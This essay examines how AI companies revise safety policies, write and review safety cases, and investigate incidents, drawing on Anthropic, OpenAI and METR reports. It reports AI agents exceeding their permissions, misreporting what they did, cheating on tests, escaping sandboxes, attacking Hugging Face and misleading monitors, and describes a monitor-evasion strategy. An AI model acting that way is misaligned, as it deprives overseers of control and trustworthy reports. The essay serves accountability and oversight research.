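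A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it before a release. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard already didn't require protection against insiders working for a highly capable state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the model from a skilled employee who wanted to steal it.

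Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little to that danger. The argument would apply to any model with similar abilities, which counts in its favour. But Anthropic must have been close to a release decision by then. If it could not have met the older standard on 22 May, the revision allowed it to comply when it would otherwise have been in breach. The explanation in its changelog does not settle whether it could have met that standard.

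Three dates would help settle such cases: when the company first saw the result, when it approved the new rule, and when it released the model. If Larkfield sees Heron reach the pumps on 3 May and approves a looser rule on 10 May, investigators should judge a June release by the old rule. If Larkfield approves the change in April, before anyone has tested Heron, investigators have much less reason to be suspicious. Outsiders can usually find out when a model was released and when a new policy took effect, but companies tend not to disclose when they first saw the result.

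Published versions at least make the comparison possible. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026, with reasons for the changes. For several minor revisions, it also provides a copy with every change marked. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four dated versions. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A rule that changes apply only to models whose testing has not yet begun would remove much of the doubt, but neither company's policy includes one.

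Old versions of a policy are less helpful when a company stops measuring something. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. Under the new version, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. It had rated earlier models no higher than medium for persuasion, which the old rules allowed, so o3 probably would not have breached them. But OpenAI no longer had to produce the rating that could have confirmed this. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it made the revision to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and to strengthen the requirements for reducing them.

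Anthropic made the largest change to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, according to GovAI, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic now states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

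The argument is reasonable about the world as a whole, but the new policy leaves less for an inquiry to test. Training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards breached the old policy. The new one allows it if Anthropic writes down why the benefits justify the risk and gets the required approvals. Investigators would have to decide whether the evidence supported those reasons, which is much harder than showing that someone ignored a rule.

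The new policy improves the record in another way by requiring Anthropic to explain its overall judgement of the risk, review internal deployments made between reports, and disclose where it departed from the safeguards it had described. These requirements make it easier to tell whether the company knowingly accepted a risk or never noticed it.

The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". So Anthropic did not break its word by using a power it had reserved, but anyone who relied on the commitment to pause as a fixed limit overestimated the protection it gave.

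Some revisions are meant to explain what a threshold means. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, since readers could have taken it to mean a doubling in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. The company has found this threshold hard to define, and the July change could be an honest clarification. Even so, the same model could meet the threshold under one reading of the April text but not under the July text, so a claim that a model is below the threshold should cite the policy's version number.

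Revisions can tighten rules too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its framework. OpenAI considered the original, largely written in 2023, out of date for models that can hack by themselves. The company stopped work before its rules required it to, so the pause would not appear in a count of breaches.

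### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

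Every step from hazard to decision seems to have worked. Someone had asked about these behaviours, the tests showed them, researchers raised the results, and the company gave up a planned launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let such problems block a release, and here it did. But this was an easier case than GPT-4o because the scores were bad, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop a launch when the scores were good and a few experts felt uneasy.

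The published framework probably didn't force the decision, because its three tracked categories don't include dishonesty towards users or acting without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI's announcement did not specify how high the bar was. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, similarly criticised the company for not publicly defining what it meant by staying within scope. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed rule or executives decided case by case.

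Comparing a model with its predecessor also doesn't show, on its own, whether the model is safe enough, because the predecessor may have been very safe or dangerous. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but pointed out that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Since OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody will find out from its use whether the alarm was false.

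The circumstances may have made stopping easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under that much scrutiny could expect credit for caution and severe criticism for another incident. The decision may still have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit and argues that a private company should not make such decisions.

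OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved 6.1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour when staff begin using it internally, before the protections for public release. Seven weeks is a short time to fix two faults, though OpenAI may already have been working on 6.2. The new model may have improved on 6.1, or OpenAI may have changed its standard for release. Running both models on the same two sets of tests, with the same scoring, would help distinguish these explanations.

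Good scores on those tests would not be enough. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem's cause. Evaluators would also need to try GPT-6.2 Astra on new tasks that give it an incentive to exceed its permissions or misreport what it has done. They would need to run GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tasks to check that the tasks can still reveal the fault.

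## Where safety cases break, according to their reviewers

Running GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor on the same tasks would give OpenAI evidence, but someone would still have to argue that the scores justify a release. People often make that argument in a meeting and leave little record of it. In a safety case, the developer writes the argument down before the release, so reviewers can look for weak steps beforehand and investigators can look for them afterwards.

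### The parts of a case

A safety case starts from a top claim. Larkfield's might be that selling Heron carries no more than a 1% risk of a serious attack on a utility. The supporting sub-claims are that attackers have at most a 10% chance of getting past Heron's refusals, and that Larkfield's monitoring would miss at most 10% of the attacks that get past them. Test results support each figure. Multiplying the two figures gives 1%, assuming the two safeguards fail independently. The chief executive then approves the case, with any unanswered objections attached.

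Suppose an attacker tells Heron that the pumps belong to a training exercise. Heron treats the claim as true and repeats it in its reasoning. The monitor reads that reasoning and treats the claim as true too. If the monitor misses 80% of the attacks that get past Heron, the risk is 8%. Both test results were accurate for the attacks that the evaluators tried, but it was a mistake to multiply them.

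| Break in the case | Example at Larkfield | Failure it points to |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is missing | Nobody wrote a claim about staff using Heron inside the company | Failure to ask |
| The evidence is false or weak | Evaluators tried the monitor only on attacks that its designers already knew | Evaluator failure |
| The evidence does not support the inference | The case multiplies the two figures although one trick can beat both safeguards | Decision failure (evidence misread) |
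| The approver ignores an open objection | An engineer had pointed out the trick, and nobody answered before the chief executive signed | Decision failure (evidence ignored) |

Evaluators who wrote the bad inference overstated their results and are partly at fault. But an executive who signs a safety case can compare the evidence with the conclusion, since both are in the same document. Blame for a false assumption is harder to assign. The evaluators failed if they checked it badly, but if nobody ordered a check, the failure was in not asking for one.

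### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on that case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

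Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, then gave the ministry the misleading impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

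BAE Systems' analysis was an evaluator failure, and its account of that analysis to the ministry was a reporting failure. The ministry's approval was a decision failure, because its own team had received reports that included the open hazards.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thought the format itself was partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe. Her advice addresses what engineers should look for, but not who has the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers looked for danger before the Challenger launch, but they still had to prove it.

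Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes a search for counter-arguments. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), call these "defeaters" and want authors to record each one and how they dealt with it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and rename them "risk cases" to remind their authors what they were for.

The defenders are right that people can still challenge an argument once it is written down. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and that didn't help. Someone must have the time, access and inclination to look for counter-arguments. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test because METR has reviewed several and published its objections.

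### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by distorting safety research or hiding flaws in code. It rated the risk from the models then in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as very low but not fully negligible. This assessment relied on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

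In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed an inference behind the claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would need to plan in writing, where monitors could see the plan. METR thought that keeping quiet about a bad motive, or recognising a test, might be simple enough to do without writing anything down. This objection only slightly lowered METR's confidence, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

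METR relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which it could not verify directly. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that no one had seen the model underperform on purpose. It then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not read them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially.

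One of those answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This supports the defenders of safety cases, since an outsider's question exposed a weak premise that Anthropic had accepted. But METR could not have found the answer if Anthropic had not rechecked and reported the result honestly.

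### A sound conclusion from a weak survey

By February 2026 the main model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with that rating but marked themselves "uncertain" about one of its four main supports, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

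METR had two main reasons. First, Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. Second, people had seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, such as cheating on METR's own tasks, so METR suspected there was more to find. METR added that it would have been less confident in the overall rating if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence from outside the case.

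Anthropic's February report also covered the risk that AI might automate research and speed it up dangerously. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

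METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached that figure. Anthropic asked the five employees who had originally given more worrying answers to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers implied low risk. Four of the five then gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, as METR (2026) pointed out in its original review.

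The miscount matters less than the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would still have produced its most reassuring possible result, so it could not support a conclusion that the risk was very low. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, which may have made some of them more likely to say no.

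METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The miscount was a fault in the evidence, and treating "below 50%" as "very low" was a misreading, but neither led to a missed risk. An investigator who finds a bad inference in a safety case still has to show that the hazard was real.

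### The April report and its monitors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released to only a few customers. Its argument has two "pillars": the model was unlikely to attempt serious harm, and Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably stop or expose most attempts. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.

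Anthropic disclosed a good deal of evidence against itself. In its latest exercise, its auditors failed to detect a model it had deliberately trained to put bugs in code, though its monitors caught the behaviour. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the internal-use monitors and found a strategy they caught about 0% of the time. Anthropic argued that this weakness was tolerable because Mythos Preview had no information about it and no way to practise. Three days later, Anthropic corrected its description of a separate stress test to say that it had covered only one key component of its training monitors, not the full system.

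Anthropic also argued in the April report that a model that attacked at least once would probably attack several times, giving the monitors several chances, but its arithmetic doesn't support this. It considered a model that attacks at random, at whatever rate makes exactly one attack most likely. With many opportunities, that model has about a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. Anthropic correctly concluded that the model would probably attack either never or at least twice, but if it attacks at all, it is more likely to attack once than several times.

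But the original sentence was about models that do attack. Excluding the 37% that never attack, the chance of a repeat is 26 out of 63, or about 42%, and it is lower for a model that attacks more rarely. The calculation is still useful as a limit on how often a model could attack exactly once, and Anthropic had other reasons to think that Mythos Preview could not time an attack well. But it does not show that the monitors would usually get a second chance. Publishing the argument lets readers check this.

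### What the summer incidents tested

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 happened while models were taking hacking tests. In April, Anthropic had concluded that its monitoring would probably produce evidence of egregious behaviour when staff used Mythos Preview as an agent. It also wrote that this monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, and that errors in setting up its sandboxes might let a model escape.

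So the incidents did not contradict the claim about monitoring, because they happened in an area that it left out. The scope failed because Anthropic had analysed six ways a model might do harm, from sabotaging safety research to running unauthorised copies of itself, and none was an attack on a stranger during a test. In the table's terms, a claim was missing, which points to a failure to ask.

Anthropic could fairly defend the "very low" rating by saying that the report was about far graver outcomes than these break-ins. That defence is weaker for the gap, since the company had already described both weaknesses that made the incidents hard to prevent and slow to find. Around the same time, its leaders were starting the company-wide security effort that later overlooked evaluations too. Either they read the passage on monitoring and overlooked its warning, or the warning did not reach the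 people who could act on it even though the company had published it.

None of the incidents involved Mythos Preview, so they provide little evidence about whether Anthropic judged that model's character correctly. The February report allows a closer comparison, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. According to Anthropic (2026), the model did this after it was unable to abort its task. Nobody found the transcript until August, so neither Anthropic's February argument nor METR's review covered it.

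In February, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across situations, and METR agreed. The January incident doesn't refute this, since Anthropic has found no sign that the model had a goal beyond finishing its exercise. But the evidence was incomplete, and a claim about hidden goals gave little assurance that a model wouldn't do harm while pursuing an assigned one. METR's suspicion that the assessment had missed other misbehaviour was well founded.

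Mythos 5's attack also raises doubts about treating the two pillars as separate. The model's insistence that the internet was a simulation helped it continue the attack and, in Anthropic's later test, also misled a monitor. Larkfield's problem with the training exercise was the same. The later test shows why a reviewer should ask whether one fault could defeat both defences, though it doesn't show that the April monitors would have failed in the same way.

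### A safeguard that was switched off

Some flaws in a safety case are invisible to anyone who has only the document. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against people using its more capable models to make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that these filters had not run on contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

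METR had not reviewed the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and reading them would probably not have revealed the gap in the filters' coverage of contractor chats. Someone had to check which chats the filters covered. If the staff who ran the contractor chats knew about the gap and the report's authors did not, this was a reporting failure. If nobody had checked, the authors lacked the evidence their claim relied on. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger, but the authors could weigh that only if they knew about the gap.

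### What the page keeps and what it loses

The April report documents that Anthropic knew, before it discovered any of the incidents, that its monitoring skipped most evaluations. OpenAI published nothing comparable about its test network before the Hugging Face breach, so investigators have to use alerts and actions to reconstruct what OpenAI's staff believed.

A finished safety case leaves out the arguments that took place during drafting. METR's review of the pilot originally listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the objections, but readers can't see what they were. METR handled this better in 2026 by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised sabotage reports, along with a list of the eight issues it dropped and one more that private correspondence had already resolved.

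Private correspondence can also change how reviewers interpret the evidence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a side task. It then told METR that those experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

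Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's reviews. METR reports that the company did not use it, and that METR was free to disclose that the 2026 reviews of the February reports were under way, so readers could have noticed if one never appeared. The reviews vary in depth more than their similar titles suggest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Such a review can catch a bad inference but has almost no chance of discovering that a transcript went unread or that a filter isn't running.

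Outsiders also can't tell from a published case whether the person who approved it had read it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) puts the August report at 186 pages. A signature on a document that long doesn't show whether the chief executive noticed a paragraph about unmonitored tests, just as the ministry's acceptance of the Nimrod case didn't show that its team had studied the open hazards. A short written reply from the approver to each acknowledged gap would be much better evidence.

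## What insiders, courts and outside investigators can establish

A colleague may remember whether an executive noticed a paragraph about unmonitored tests, a lawyer may find the answer in an email, and an investigator with enough access can ask. But much of what these sources have made public about AI companies is about other things, usually what a model did or how rushed staff felt. Such accounts help tell evaluator failure from decision failure only if they also show who knew what, and when.

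### The rush before GPT-4o's first launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the update that made it flatter people. That July, three people anonymously told The Washington Post that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because its leaders had already chosen a launch date. The tests took about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

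Neither side denies that the work was stressful, so the dispute is about whether the hurry made the tests worse. Logs showing which planned tests staff shortened or dropped could settle that, but memories of pressure can't. The party invitation is useful because it has a date. If it went out before the first test, the leaders expected to launch before anyone had a result. That wouldn't prove they would have ignored a bad result, since they could still have cancelled the party.

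The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a post-launch analysis had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If the report is right, a rushed test missed something, and whoever set the launch date shares the blame. But OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated the model medium for persuasion, which was low enough for release. Dated copies of both analyses would show whether the rating had changed. The accounts don't identify anyone who was harmed, so they are better evidence of a weak process than of a missed risk.

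Insiders can usually testify only to sending a warning or to receiving it, not to both. Boisjoly could tell the Rogers Commission what he had argued on the evening before the Challenger launch, but the commission needed Reinartz to confirm that the objections had gone no higher. Similarly, an evaluator at Larkfield could swear that she sent a warning about Heron without knowing whether the chief executive opened it.

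### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026 OpenAI and three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave conflicting accounts of why the company had dismissed them. The news broke on 1 October, and the researchers published a letter a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and denied mishandling sensitive information.

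Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

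Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. The messages to METR, the policy in force when the researchers sent them, and the record of how OpenAI had treated similar cases would settle much of the dispute. OpenAI has not said specifically what the three did, and neither side points to a hazard that the company missed as a result.

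The dispute matters more for how investigators should read OpenAI's later records. The researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the lack of written objections in a file is weaker evidence that nobody objected, and some future reporting failures will leave no trace.

Other insider claims about OpenAI are vaguer. In a letter to the company, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a policy research group, mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such an incident. Either claim could help show that the people in charge failed, rather than the tests, but only with a date, a description of the incident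 or warning, and the name of someone who was told about it.

### Allegations, documents and verdicts

Courts can compel people to hand over those details, but a lawsuit starts with much less information. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT isolated their son, validated harmful ideas and guided him to his death. His father told a Senate panel that the company had put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety. In its court answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The chat logs could support both descriptions, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and encourage despair in the same conversation.

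The family also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week. The family's lawyers made this claim before OpenAI had to give them its internal files, so it probably repeats the 2024 newspaper accounts rather than independently confirming them.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

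These are all still claims, and the number of them doesn't show whether evaluators or executives were at fault. What a suit can establish depends on how far it gets:

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint | What the plaintiff accuses the company of | Whether it happened |
| A user's chat logs | What the chatbot wrote, and when | Whether anyone at the company knew |
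| Internal messages disclosed in the case | Who sent a warning, who received it, and when | What people said aloud, and what the lawyers left out |
| Sworn testimony | What a named person admits or denies knowing | Whether that person remembers accurately |
| A verdict | That the plaintiff proved what the law required | Often, which step in the company's process failed |
| A settlement | That both sides preferred to stop | Nearly everything |

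A verdict is less informative than it sounds, because a jury can find a product defective without working out whether anyone tested it. Lawyers seeking punitive damages from a corporation in California, where the Raines sued, also have to ask who at the top knew about the danger. They must show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct, or authorised or approved it. The attorneys general have a related reason to ask, since a good way to show that a company misled the public is to compare its statements with what its staff were telling one another.

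If OpenAI settles before trial, the public may never see the answers.

### METR's proposal, and the inquiry it was able to run

Outside investigators can work much faster than courts if a company lets them in. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed a process for such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would ask which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

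METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The proposal would investigate models much more ambitiously than people. It mainly aims to establish what "motives" drove an agent and how training produced them. Investigators would interview staff, but none of the questions The Decoder lists is about who approved the run or what that person had been told.

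The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on much narrower terms for the Hugging Face inquiry, as Wijk and colleagues report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed.

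The inquiry's terms left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the inquiry's broad scope and terms.

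Within those limits, the investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group. They often reasoned explicitly about cheating, which suggests that a competent check could have revealed the hazard.

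But the investigators could say almost nothing about people's decisions. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July both fall within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covers them. A longer period would have included the sighting in late May, but with the same questions the investigators would still have studied the agent and not how the person who saw it responded. An inquiry can therefore diagnose a model well and leave the human decisions unexamined. One expert told Scientific American that describing such incidents as AI "going rogue" risks having much the same effect.

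### Whether such an inquiry is worth having

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objects that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Three people had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. They had to rely for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and one of them semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers themselves warned that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

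Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in the answer because it would like to do this work itself. Still, an evaluator working in the company's offices would be much better placed to learn who had ignored an alert.

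In an unusually frank defence, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they were conscious of the danger of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had identified, and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

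Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outsiders do more good by producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers can then judge the evaluators as well as the company, which makes an overly friendly evaluator easier to spot. Cotra agrees with the critics on one large point, that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer.

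Publishing the evidence lets readers check whether METR was too kind to OpenAI in interpreting the transcripts, but it doesn't make up for the inquiry's limited scope, because readers can't reinterpret the minutes of a meeting that nobody was allowed to ask about. On the whole the inquiry was clearly worth having, but it would be a mistake to cite it as an independent finding about OpenAI's management.

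Outside investigators have since gained a little more access. METR's *Updates* reports that two outsiders spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry had excluded examining safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future reviews at Anthropic to have different terms.

Two senators have asked OpenAI questions that METR could not. In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asks when the company's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations, and whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent Altman 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. A dated answer to Blumenthal's question about when the committee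 learned of the breaches would help to show whether there was a reporting failure, though the letters themselves prove nothing. Senate committees, unlike METR, can issue subpoenas.

### Collections of incidents

Researchers have also begun to collect incidents to look for patterns that no single case shows. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping sandboxes, fabricating results or covering their tracks. METR (2026) rates its incidents on how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it did to avoid detection, but neither scale covers what the staff knew.

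Lemieux and Abouzeid come closer to what an inquiry needs, because they rate confidence in who acted separately from confidence in why. They coded 18 incidents from 2026, leaving out any known only from the press, and grouped them into 16 entries. They have high confidence that an AI agent was responsible in 13 entries, but high confidence in the explanation in only one, an academic experiment on pricing. The distinction is useful because an explanation can fail when the attribution holds. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of why its models had attacked real organisations, but not its statement that they had. However, the ratings cover only explanations of the agent's behaviour, so even a high one would not show why a manager let the run continue.

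Both collections depend on what companies detect and disclose. Suppose one company has 40 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while another has 100 and detects 20%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 32 incidents and the second 20, so the safer and more watchful company looks worse. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) doesn't rely on company disclosure because it draws on public sources, but these will rarely reveal what happens in a private test run. The essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack another company.

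Lemieux and Abouzeid also acknowledge that they have no cases in which nothing went wrong. In a hypothetical set of 18 published incidents, staff had let an earlier alert pass in 12. If they let only 15 alerts pass all year, 80% of those came before an incident, and ignoring them was reckless. If they let 1,200 pass, only 1% did, and stopping for every alert would have meant 1,188 needless halts. A collection of incidents contains the 12 but not the total number of alerts that staff let pass. It also leaves out cases in which someone raised an alarm, a manager stopped the run and nobody outside heard about it, which are the ones a company would most want to learn from.

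### What new laws will put on record

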